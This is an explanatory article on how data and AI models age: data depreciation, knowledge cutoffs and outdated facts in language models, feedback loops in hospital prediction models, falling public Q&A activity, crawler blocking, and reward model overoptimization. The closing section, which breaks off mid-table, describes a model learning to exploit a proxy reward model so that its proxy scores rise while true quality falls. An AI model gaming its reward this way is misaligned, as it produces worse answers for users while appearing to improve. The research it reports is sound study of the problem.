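The Reddit half-lives apply to datasets of 100 MB, and a larger dataset would lose its value faster. To see why, suppose 50% of a shop's customers paid by card last year and 55% do now. The shop wants to know the current share but has only last year's records. A million of them would give an estimate of almost exactly 50%, which is 5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 100 current customers would typically also be off by about 5 points, so the million old records are worth only about 100 new ones.

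| Old records | New records that would do as well | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 90 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99 | 0.01% |

With ten records, chance variation in the sample causes far more error than the change in customers' habits, so old records are nearly as good as new ones. With a million, almost all of the error comes from the records being old, and adding more old records can't reduce the error from their age.

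Valavi and colleagues prove more generally that if the distribution of the data has changed, even an infinite amount of old data is worth only a finite amount of new data. They conclude that no single discount rate can describe the loss, because the rate depends on the dataset's size as well as its age. In their measurements on Reddit, larger datasets lost a larger share of their value. Today's language models learn from far more than 100 MB, so a half-life of eight years is probably too long for their training data.

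### The economics of tracking a moving target

Economists have reached a similar result by treating data as a way to track something that keeps moving. In *A Model of the Data Economy* (2026), Farboodi and Veldkamp imagine a firm that wants to use the best production technique, which changes over time. Write s(t) for the best technique at time t, measured as a distance from its long-run average. It changes according to

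s(t+1) = ρ × s(t) + shock

The persistence, ρ (rho), is the fraction of today's position that carries over to the next period. The shock is random, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The firm sees only noisy measurements of s(t), one from each data point.

The firm's stock of knowledge, Ω(t) (omega), is the precision of its estimate, defined as 1 divided by the expected squared error. If the firm uses today's data to predict tomorrow's position, the expected squared error goes from 1/Ω(t) to ρ²/Ω(t) + σ². Turning that back into a precision and adding what the firm learns from new data gives

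Ω(t+1) = [ρ²/Ω(t) + σ²]⁻¹ + new data

where "new data" is the number of new data points times the precision of each. This assumes the new data is about tomorrow's position. Data about today's position has to age along with the old stock, so it goes inside the brackets:

Ω(t+1) = [ρ²/(Ω(t) + new data) + σ²]⁻¹

Farboodi and Veldkamp have also used a version with some of the new information inside the brackets. When there is no new data, the two formulas are the same, and the share of knowledge lost in one period is

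depreciation rate = 1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω(t))

When ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the shock adds 0.1 to each firm's expected squared error. For a firm with a stock of 1, the error rises from 1 to 1.1, so the stock falls to 1/1.1 = 0.91, a loss of 9%. For a firm with a stock of 10, the error doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the stock falls to 5, a loss of 50%. The same added error removes a larger share of the precision when the estimate is more precise to begin with. Similarly, a rescue team that knows a drifting boat's position to within ten meters will lose nearly all of that precision in an hour, while a team that knows it only to within 50 kilometers will lose very little.

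| Periods without new data | Starting stock of 1 | Starting stock of 10 | Starting stock of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 5 | 9.1 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

After ten periods, the firm that began with a hundred times as much knowledge has only about twice as much. The decline also slows, so there is no single half-life. The stock of 10 takes one period to halve, two more to halve again, and four more to halve a third time.

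When ρ is low, the rate can understate how much value the firm's data loses, because Ω includes what the firm knows just from the long-run average. With ρ = 0 and σ² = 0.1, the average alone gives a precision of 10. A firm with a stock of 12 would drop to 10 in one period. The formula gives a loss of 17%, although the firm's old data has become worthless.

Bhutani, Ordoñez and Veldkamp (2026), in *The Missing Value of Data*, estimated the rate for real companies. They compared more than 12,000 annual revenue forecasts by US public companies with the revenue that followed, and treated more accurate forecasts as a sign of more data. For the median firm they estimated that ρ was 0.815, σ² about 0.0063 and Ω about 563. The depreciation rate is then

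1 − 1/(0.815² + 0.0063 × 563) ≈ 0.76

A loss of 76% a year means a half-life of just under six months, compared with eight years for Reddit text. The difference in tasks helps explain the gap. Predicting the next word depends largely on grammar and common phrases, which barely change in a decade, while a company's revenue can change a lot in a year. The 76% is also an estimate from a model of how firms learn, and nobody checked it by training a system on old and new data. Managers may forecast well because they know about signed contracts or planned store closures, which has little to do with how much data they hold.

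Accounting rules, by contrast, apply a fixed rate to all data. Farboodi and Veldkamp give this rate as 30% a year in one passage, based on writing the data off over three years, and as 6.6% in another, based on fifteen years. Both rates are far below the estimate for the median firm, though 6.6% is close to the figure for all of Reddit.

### Old archives and new data

A firm that keeps collecting data eventually reaches a point where new data just replaces what it loses. With ρ = 1 and σ² = 0.1 again, the first formula gives these results:

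| New data each period | Stock it can sustain | Share of the stock from older data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 10 | 16.2 | 38% |

Firms that collect little data depend almost entirely on their archives, and the more they collect, the more they depend on recent data. For a firm that already collects a lot, doubling the flow of new data from 5 to 10 raises its stock of data by only 62%. Bhutani and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the median firm's private data is new each year. The flow of new data roughly doubled over the two decades they studied, but its yearly value stayed at around $700 per employee for most of that time, because firms that already forecast well gain less from more data.

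Valavi and colleagues argue that a huge archive does little to protect a company from competitors if the data ages quickly. In the card example, a new shop with 400 current records would have about half the error of a rival with a million old ones.

They add that old data can do harm. If the rival also had 400 current records and pooled them with its million old ones, its answer would still be about 50%, and its error would be twice what it would get from the current records alone. Valavi and colleagues therefore suggest deleting old data whenever the gain in relevance outweighs the loss in size. But the harm comes from treating old records as if they were new. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, old data never hurts, because the firm weights it by how informative it still is. Valavi and colleagues agree that reweighting is better than deleting in principle, but point out that the right weights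 keep changing as a dataset grows and take a lot of computation to recalculate.

Large companies may keep their lead even if their archives lose value quickly, because a company with a big archive usually has many customers who supply it with new data every day. Fast-aging data makes that customer base more valuable. Valavi and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of new data could help dominant firms. Farboodi and Veldkamp describe a loop in which customers produce data, data improves the product, and the better product attracts more customers. A newcomer may have to sell at a loss to get the loop started.

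Long records can also show how things change, which recent data alone can't. A shop with one year of sales data can't tell whether its December peak happens every year. Veldkamp and Chung (2024), in *Data and the Aggregate Economy*, describe a study in which Amazon's sales forecasts improved the longer a product had been on sale, but not as the number of products grew.

Old data is also useful when people still want to know about the past. *TiC-LM* (2025) describes more than 150 experiments in which researchers kept training language models on successive snapshots of the web. Models trained only on the new snapshots got much worse at predicting text from older ones, and mixing old text back in was essential to prevent this. The researchers note that such forgetting isn't always harmful. A fraud detection model may not need to recognize a scam that ended in 2015, but people still ask chatbots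 about events from that year.

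## Outdated knowledge in language models

A language model learns facts from its training text, so it contains little information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date when its developer stopped collecting that text. People keep asking about the present, so a model that isn't updated receives both unfamiliar inputs (questions about new events) and old questions whose answers have changed (concept drift).

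Companies usually publish one cutoff date for each model, but a model's knowledge rarely stops on a single day.

### Why the cutoff is blurred

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated the cutoffs of 35 models from their answers to 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, with about seven questions for each week. The researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could have predicted, such as the date of an actor's death. Another model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for agreement with the correct one. An algorithm then looked for dates when the average score changed abruptly.

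| Model | Cutoff according to the company | Cutoff according to the model | Measured breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

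Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points on questions about events before February 2023 and declined to answer 29% of them. It averaged 0.93 points and declined 47% for events from then until December 2024, and averaged 0.05 points and declined 95% for later events. Refusals make the cutoff harder to measure, because a company can train a model to decline questions about recent events even if the training data covered some of them.

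Pęzik and colleagues suggest that partial cutoffs come from separate stages of training, such as a main stage that ended in early 2023 and a smaller update later. But at least 13 of the models, from nine companies, have a break in February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same month. The cause may be something the models share, such as the available web text or the choice of questions. The questions can't have become harder for every model, though, since Grok-4's scores held steady until late 2024. The algorithm also fits the scores as flat stretches separated by jumps, so it would turn a gradual decline into one or two breaks.

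Web text blurs the cutoff further, because pages collected in 2024 include many written years earlier. Cheng and colleagues (2024) therefore estimated an "effective" cutoff by checking which month's version of a set of documents a model predicts best. Pęzik and colleagues report that these dates often differed from the official ones, partly because the training data contained old web pages and repeated copies. The effective date can also vary by topic. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) examined 18 recurring facts in small models with a cutoff around 2023 and found that the models' answers were current for some facts and years behind for others.

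### Missing facts

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues gave an early account of the problem in *Mind the Gap* (2021). They trained language models on news and scientific abstracts written before late 2017, then tested them on text from 2018 and 2019. For comparison, they trained other models on the same amount of text, some of it from those two years.

One study compared language models trained on older and more recent text by measuring their perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely words. The older models' perplexity was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection of text. The gap widened over two years, and grew fastest for names and numbers. Larger models had the same problem, and a model trained on recent text could outperform a model 60% larger that wasn't.

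Words that had become common only after training, such as "Novichok", were especially hard to predict. Their perplexity was about 110, compared with 22 for all words. It fell from 695 at a word's first appearance in an article to 76 at its second, if the first was still in the model's context window. The model could copy a new word from earlier in the article even though its weights held little information about it.

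A missing fact does less harm if the model admits that it doesn't know, but models often don't admit it. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell real references to scientific papers from invented ones. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged as invented 41.1% of the real references in the main set, which were nearly all to papers from 2021 to 2023. For real papers from 2024 and 2025, the share rose to 75.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which have later training cutoffs, flagged only 12.0% and 7.3% of the newer papers, about the same as for older ones. They may be better at handling unfamiliar papers, or they may just have seen these papers in training.

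### Stale facts

A fact that has changed since a model learned it can do more harm than one it never learned, because the model already has an outdated answer to give. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) studied this problem with German law in *Asking For An Old Friend*. In one of their examples, a tenant receives notice to leave in February 2025 and objects by email. Such an objection required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but since January 1, 2025, an email has been enough. A model trained only on the old rule would incorrectly classify the objection as invalid.

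The researchers tested two models on 115 questions like this, all about amendments that took effect after November 1, 2024, later than either model's cutoff.

| | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct conclusion from memory | 40% | 24% |
| Fully correct reasoning from memory | 0% | 0% |
| Correct conclusion with the right version of the law supplied | 83% | 83–87% |
| Questions declined when answering from memory | 0 | 22 |

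Many of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing would have got about half of those right. Both models did worse than that. Claude's refusals explain part of its low score, but the old law also pointed toward the wrong answer, since the researchers had selected cases where the amendment mattered. Supplying the current text fixed most of the wrong conclusions, which suggests that outdated law was a bigger problem than poor legal reasoning. Even then, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning.

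The results don't show how often a lawyer would run into the problem, because every question was about a law that had changed.

A model can also give the old answer even when it has learned the new one. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam reduced its 63 provinces to 34. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned about the reform. They then asked which province an old address was in. When the question contained no date, 14 of the 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a post-reform date to the question raised this to as much as 100%.

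The placement of the date also mattered. Phan and Nguyen tested 12 models without extended reasoning, putting the current date in the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Ten of the models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. When the date was in the question and reasoning was on, seven of eight models never did this. A later cutoff therefore does not always stop a model from giving outdated answers.

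Vietnam may be an extreme case, because the reform was recent and changed thousands of addresses at once. Phan and Nguyen describe a study by Hossain and colleagues (2026) of changes in who holds official positions, in which four models favored a previous holder over the newer one in only 4% to 10% of the changes.

### Why recent facts are weak even before the cutoff

Two studies from 2026 found that models' scores decline more gradually than they would if the models had learned everything up to their cutoff equally well. In that case, scores would stay level until the cutoff and then drop.

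*LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 29 versions of three popular Python libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions that programmers use in their own code. The study separated stable functions, which stayed the same in every version, from evolving ones, which developers had added, removed or changed. The models had to complete code from real projects, identify functions from descriptions and recall the inputs that a function accepts. They worked from memory, without extended reasoning.

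Scores on stable functions were about the same for old and new versions, but scores on evolving functions fell as the versions became newer. For models whose cutoff fell within the range of release dates, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points before the cutoff and a further 8.3 points after it, so more than a third of the decline came before the cutoff. The stable functions are a good control because they came from the same releases as the evolving ones and differed only in not having changed.

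GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cutoffs later than the release of every library version tested, but they still did worse on evolving functions than on stable ones, and the gap was widest for the newest versions. Extended reasoning raised scores, but the pattern remained. For GPT-5.1 on one library, the gap grew from 7.5 points for the oldest version to 24.8 for the newest without extended reasoning, and from 5.2 to 21.7 with it.

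This test covers both missing and outdated knowledge, since an evolving function may be new or an old one whose inputs have changed. When the models listed a function's inputs, usually 6% to 14% of the inputs they gave belonged to a different version, and often a larger share matched no version. Telling the models which version to use made little difference, but describing the function they needed raised their scores by 10 to 20 points.

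For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that had changed. Each question offered the new recommendation, the old one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the new recommendation 71% of the time and the old one 15% of the time.

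When Guan and colleagues grouped the questions by the year of the newer guideline, accuracy declined roughly linearly, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. This evidence is weaker than the software study's, because the questions for each year covered different subjects and there were no unchanged recommendations for comparison. Some of the decline could have come from harder questions about recent guidelines.

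Both teams propose that recent facts have had less time to accumulate in text. To see how strong this effect could be, suppose people had written about a rule at a constant rate for ten years before it changed, and everyone switched to the new rule that day.

| Time between the change and the cutoff | Share of the text that gives the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1% |
| 1 year | 9% |
| 5 years | 33% |
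| 10 years | 50% |

If a rule changed a year before the cutoff, the training data would include the new rule, but text stating the old one would outnumber text stating the new one by ten to one. The imbalance could be worse in software, because many projects keep using old versions for years.

Neither team tested the explanation by counting how often each fact appeared in the training data, but Cipollone and colleagues have some indirect evidence for it. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 model, which they say learned from the same data, declined almost in parallel, although the largest had more than ten times as many weights as the smallest. This would be expected if the data caused the decline.

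The same explanation might account for an apparent contradiction between the Vietnamese and medical results. The models usually gave the old province, but they recalled new medical guidelines much better than old ones. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier guideline had recommended, and gave its year, the models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were for the latest version. Many of the "new" guidelines were already several years old, so people had had time to write about them, whereas the Vietnamese reform was very recent. A model may tend to give whichever version appeared more often in its training data, and be poor at matching facts to dates. Prior and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked newer models about cases that fell under an earlier version of the law. Answering from memory, the models reached the right conclusion in only 35% to 50% of the cases that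 depended on a single provision.

### Reasoning about new material

So far the declines have been in factual knowledge. Some tests also show that models do worse on programming problems published after their cutoff, which could mean that they reason less well about new material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence against this explanation.

Researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 through June 2025. They used a model to turn theorems from 1,098 of the papers into 1,643 questions, each requiring more than five steps to solve. They then tested eight of the leading models of the time, whose cutoffs ranged from October 2023 to January 2025. On average, accuracy was 2.19 percentage points higher on questions from after a model's cutoff than on those from before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

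They then removed important words from the summaries of 400 of the papers and asked three of the models to fill them in. This time accuracy was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower for papers published after the cutoff. On an earlier set of papers, the drop was 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models. Both kinds of question came from the same source, but a model that had seen a paper's summary could fill in the blanks from memory.

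To check whether memory was responsible, Zhang and colleagues used a model with public training data and chose 40 papers from that data. They estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the generated questions.

They also rewrote 400 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a test where GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on problems published after their training cutoffs. The same code still solved each problem, but the decline largely disappeared. The models had probably scored too high on the older problems because they had memorized some of them, not because newer problems were harder for them to solve.

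Rewording made less difference to questions about current events from Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini's decline shrank only from 7.6 points to 5.0. The remaining decline makes sense if the model lacked the facts, because rewording a question can't supply them. However, missing facts don't explain why GPT-4 went from a decline of 1.0 point to a gain of 2.8.

Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with the studies of law and software. A theorem from 2025 would also have been true in 2023, and a model can work out the answer if the question contains the definitions it needs, but answering a question about an amended law requires the amendment itself. The generated questions therefore test reasoning and provide little evidence of whether a model's facts are current.

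The small rise in accuracy remains unexplained. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent papers may contain more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If so, that could hide a slight decline in how well models handle new subjects, though there is no sign of a large decline.

### Which losses count as deterioration

A lower score on recent questions counts as deterioration only if the model's performance for its users has fallen since release.

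| What the test detects | Main examples | Does it count as deterioration? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from after the cutoff are missing | News questions, real papers flagged as fake | Yes, if users ask about recent events |
| Facts have changed since the cutoff | Amended German laws | Yes, if users need the current answer |
| Facts from just before the cutoff are weak | Software functions, medical guidelines | No, the weakness was there at release |
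| Older test questions were in the training data | Programming problems, fill-in-the-blank questions | No, the earlier score was too high |
| Reasoning has become worse | None found in the mathematics and physics questions | It would |

The third row describes a gap that is already present at release, though it can be mistaken for aging. If a function changed six months before a model's cutoff, the model may know little about the change at release, and it will know exactly as much two years later. Because the researchers asked all the questions at around the same time, a graph of accuracy against the date of each fact shows how well a model learned different periods, not how its performance changed after release.

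In the software study, the 4.8 points lost before the cutoff were therefore a weakness from the start. The further 8.3 points come closer to measuring deterioration, since programmers gradually move to versions released after the cutoff. But the loss applies only to evolving functions. If these made up a fifth of the functions a programmer used, and scores on the rest held steady, the overall score would fall by about 1.7 points. A programmer who stayed on an old version might notice no decline, while one who needed mostly new functions could see a much larger one.

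## How the signal a model learns from weakens

Retraining can fix outdated knowledge only if the new data still contains a training signal, which is useful information about what the model should do. The signal might be a record of which patients fell ill, a programmer's answer, or a score for an attempt at a task. Farach and colleagues list diminishing training signals among the ways AI decays, but "training-signal decay" is not a settled term, and researchers mostly study the problem under other names.

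The signal a model learns from can weaken in three separate ways. A model can change the outcomes that its successor learns from. People can stop producing or sharing the text that models learn from. And in reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own attempts, the scores can stop separating good attempts from bad ones.

### When a model changes its own training data

Suppose a hospital's model flags 100 patients who will all deteriorate unless they get treatment. Staff treat 60 of them in time, and those 60 recover. The hospital's records show 100 patients with the warning signs, 40 of whom deteriorated. A new model trained on these records learns that such patients have a 40% risk, although their risk without treatment is still 100%.

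What happens next depends on how staff respond to the lower figure. Suppose the share they treat in time is proportional to the risk on the screen, so that a prediction of 100% gets 60 patients treated and a prediction of 40% gets only 24. If the hospital retrains the model after every 100 patients, the results are:

| Model | Predicted risk | Treated in time | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 60 | 40 |
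| After one retraining | 40% | 24 | 76 |
| After two | 76% | 46 | 54 |
| After three | 54% | 33 | 67 |
| Eventually | 62.5% | 37.5 | 62.5 |

The predictions eventually settle at 62.5%, where they match the outcomes exactly. By the usual test of calibration, the final model is perfect and the original was off by 60 percentage points, even though using the original model saved 60 patients in every 100 and using the final one saves fewer than 38.

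Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this kind of feedback a general theory. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. The average error of a model with weights θ then becomes

error(θ) = average of loss(f_θ(x), y), over the cases (x, y) that occur when this model is in use

Changing θ now changes both the predictions and the cases. To someone who looks only at the data, this resembles concept drift, because the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

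A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data that results from its use gives back the same model, as happens in the hospital example when the model predicts 62.5%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss function has a suitable shape and the data doesn't respond too strongly to changes in the model. If these conditions aren't met, retraining may never settle. For example, if the hospital's staff saved everyone when the model predicted 100% and nobody when it predicted 0%, the retrained models would alternate between those two predictions forever.

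*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes methods that can stabilize retraining by preventing large changes from one model to the next. If the hospital averaged each new estimate with the old one, the alternating predictions would settle at 50% after one step. Half the patients would still go untreated, though, so averaging would fix the instability without recovering the lost information.

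Predictions can also be self-fulfilling. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. Their biased-coin example can be adapted to loans. Suppose half of a lender's customers would default 60% of the time at a standard interest rate, and the other half 40%. Suppose also that for every 10 points the predicted default rate is above or below 50%, the resulting interest rate raises or lowers the actual default rate by 3 points.

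If a model predicts that 60% of the riskier half will default, 63% of them do. Retraining raises the prediction to 63%, then 63.9%, and it settles at 64.3%. At that point the prediction is correct, but the lender could get a lower squared error by predicting 75%, which would raise the default rate to 67.5%. The prediction would be further from the actual default rate, but the outcomes would be more certain and therefore easier to predict. For the safer half, the same model would predict 25%, and 32.5% would default. Choosing the model with the lowest error would therefore cause more defaults among the riskier customers.

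In this example the stable model is only slightly worse than the one with the lowest error. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap can be arbitrarily large and describes a case where retraining settles on the model with the highest possible error.

### Evidence from hospitals

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated these effects using about 130,000 critical-care admissions at two American institutions. They measured the damage as a loss of specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly does not flag.

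- When they retrained a model that predicted deaths after it had been in use, its specificity fell by 9% to 39%.
- When they trained a new model for deaths at a hospital that already used one for kidney injury, the new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower.
- When they used both models at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

The second result means a hospital can spoil the data for a model it hasn't built yet. If a kidney alert prevents some deaths, the records understate how dangerous the same test results would be without the alert.

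These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on its assumptions about how often staff followed the alerts and how well the treatments worked. If staff in a real hospital ignored most alerts, the alerts would barely change the training data.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues describe the self-fulfilling version in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025). In their hypothetical example, a model gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer an artificial lung to anyone below 10%, so the patient dies, as do others like them. Retrained on these deaths, the model then predicts 0% survival for such patients, even if better equipment could by now save some of them. This can happen without anyone misusing the model.

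Successful treatment may also explain some of the decline in real systems. Kopanitsa's intensive care and sepsis models came to overestimate high risks. This would happen if staff successfully treated the patients the models flagged, but Kopanitsa linked the problem to missing and late inputs. Records of predictions and outcomes alone can't show whether treatment contributed.

### Recovering the original signal

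A randomized holdout can separate the patients' untreated risk from the effect of the alerts. The hospital hides the alert for a random sample of flagged patients and compares their outcomes with those of the other flagged patients. In the example above, if the hospital hid the alert for 100 of 1,000 flagged patients, all 100 would deteriorate, compared with 360 of the other 900. The hospital would learn that the untreated risk was still 100% and that the alerts prevented 60% of the bad outcomes. But an alert would have saved 60 of the patients in the holdout, which makes such a trial hard to justify once the benefit is clear. A lender can justify a holdout more easily, because approving a few random applicants whom it would normally reject mainly costs money.

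Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomizing whole hospitals, units or teams to use the model or not. They warn that such trials can take several years, and that patients and treatments may change enough in that time to make the model outdated.

The alternative is to record which patients received treatment and include that information in the model. The hospital's records would then show 60 treated patients with no bad outcomes and 40 untreated patients who all had bad outcomes, which is enough to recover the original risk. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems keep track of everyone affected by a model's predictions. A model can then estimate the risk under each treatment instead of a single overall risk.

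This works only if the treated and untreated patients are otherwise similar, or if the records capture how they differ. If nurses go to the sickest patients first, the untreated group will be healthier than average, and its outcomes will understate the risk of leaving everyone untreated. Randomization avoids this problem, so a small randomized holdout can be more informative than a large archive.

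### People are asking fewer questions in public

Language models learned much of their programming knowledge from public websites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. A chatbot can now answer many of those questions privately, so neither the question nor the answer appears on the site for later models to learn from.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how much of the site's decline was due to ChatGPT. In the six months after its release in November 2022, the number of questions and answers fell from about 60,000 a week to 40,000. Posting had already been declining since 2016, so they compared the site with four others where ChatGPT was less of a substitute. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and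 two were about mathematics, which it was then bad at.

After six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to those sites. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites too. The remaining posts got about the same votes as before, which suggests the site had lost better questions as well as its worst ones.

The decline has since gone much further. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives these monthly totals for questions alone:

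| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The total fell by 47% in the eight and a half years before ChatGPT, then by 99% in less than four years. Some users blame the earlier decline on quick question closures and rudeness to beginners on the site. The true decline is probably slightly steeper, because the counts exclude deleted questions and older questions have had more time to be deleted.

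At first, the site mostly lost questions that a chatbot could answer. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study in which questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. By September 2026 the whole site was getting fewer than about 1,672 questions a month, so most of the novel questions must have disappeared too.

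Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed the change through November 2025 in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend. The share of Python questions they classed as basic fell from about 33% to 7%, while the advanced share rose from 15% to 54%.

The share of advanced questions can rise even as their number falls. If Python questions also fell to 20% of their trend, there were only 20 questions for every 100 expected, and about 11 of them were advanced, instead of the expected 15. On the same assumption, basic questions fell much more, from 33 to about 1.

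The evidence on who is leaving is mixed. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines among new and experienced users in the first six months. In a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, users with high reputations withdrew faster (The News International, *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds*, 2026). Losing them could matter more for training than losing beginners, because a model learns little from a question without a good answer.

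Stack Overflow disputes that it is dying. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's reply, which cites a survey where 64% of developers said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI-generated answers. The company adds that AI developers still use its archive for training. This is true, but the archive doesn't replace the missing questions, since answers from 2022 still cover basics such as loops but not functions added in 2026.

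### Websites are blocking AI crawlers

Even when people publish new text, AI developers may not have permission to collect it. Most websites have a robots.txt file listing which pages they ask crawlers (programs that download web pages) not to visit, though crawlers can ignore the request.

In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) checked about 14,000 web domains that had supplied text for three public training collections. They counted text as restricted if its website completely blocked at least one crawler from a group of AI developers and web archives.

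| Text considered | Restricted in 2023 | Restricted in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All text in the collections | about 1% | 5–7% |
| Text from the largest sources | under 3% | 20–33% |
| News text from the largest sources | 3% | nearly 45% |

These figures overstate the loss for most individual developers. In one collection's largest sources, websites blocked OpenAI from 25.9% of the text but Meta from 4.1%. But many sites that allow crawlers in robots.txt forbid them in their terms of service. When those terms are counted, about 45% of one collection was restricted.

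Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict a further 2 to 4 percentage points of all the text by April 2025, and a further 7 to 11 points of the text from the largest sources. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) examined the websites behind a large collection of images and captions. Restrictions on crawlers mostly targeted AI, and 353,000 of the robots.txt files named Common Crawl's crawler. The collection came from Common Crawl, which obeys these files, so the researchers think many owners added the restriction after Common Crawl had copied their pages.

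If so, a new restriction leaves old copies in circulation and cuts off only the updates. Losing updates is particularly harmful for news, which quickly loses its value as training data. A developer that obeyed every restriction might have plenty of text from 2022 but much less about last month.

### Private data and paid experts

AI companies have other sources of human information. A person who asks a chatbot to fix code may paste in the error message, try the suggested fix and report that it failed. The conversation is much like a discussion on Stack Overflow, and the company may be able to train on it. Companies can also pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write answers, correct a model's mistakes or choose the better of two responses. They can also license data, as OpenAI did from Stack Overflow in 2024.

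The decline in public data therefore doesn't measure the decline in all human data. Models became much better at programming during the years when Stack Overflow lost nearly all its questions, so the loss hasn't stopped progress. But nobody knows how much better they would be if people had kept posting.

Private conversations do have disadvantages. A user whose problem is solved often leaves without saying so, and no other expert points out two years later that the solution no longer works. The data also belongs to one company, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that an early leader could learn from its users while the public data available to its competitors shrinks. Paid experts avoid some of these problems, but every answer costs money, whereas Stack Overflow's volunteers worked for free.

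*Generative AI and Data Quality* (2026) presents an economic model of the wider concern. As in Farboodi and Veldkamp's work, firms try to track a moving target. AI has access to all past records, which makes it productive, but its decisions mostly repeat what is already in them. People know less and rely more on their own observations, so their decisions add more new information to the shared data.

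In one simulation, AI becomes cheaper and takes over all production. The shared data then deteriorates, AI becomes less productive, and its share of production falls back to about 70%. This result depends on AI-generated data being worth only 8% as much as human data, an estimate from experiments where AI models trained repeatedly on their own output. The economic model gives the opposite result when AI produces the better data, as in the board game Go, where programs improved by playing against themselves. The rules of Go determine who won, so the signal doesn't depend on people.

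### Rewards that stop tracking quality

Few tasks have rules as clear as Go's. To train a chatbot to write helpful answers, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, but those answers are not always good.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the difference. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then optimized a language model against the smaller models and checked the results with the large one. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

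One of their methods generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The true score, measured as the gain over an unselected answer, followed

true score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones (it is the square root of a standard measure called the KL divergence). α is the initial benefit of optimizing, and β is how quickly the reward model's mistakes catch up with it. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, for illustration, the formula gives:

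| Answers to choose from | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
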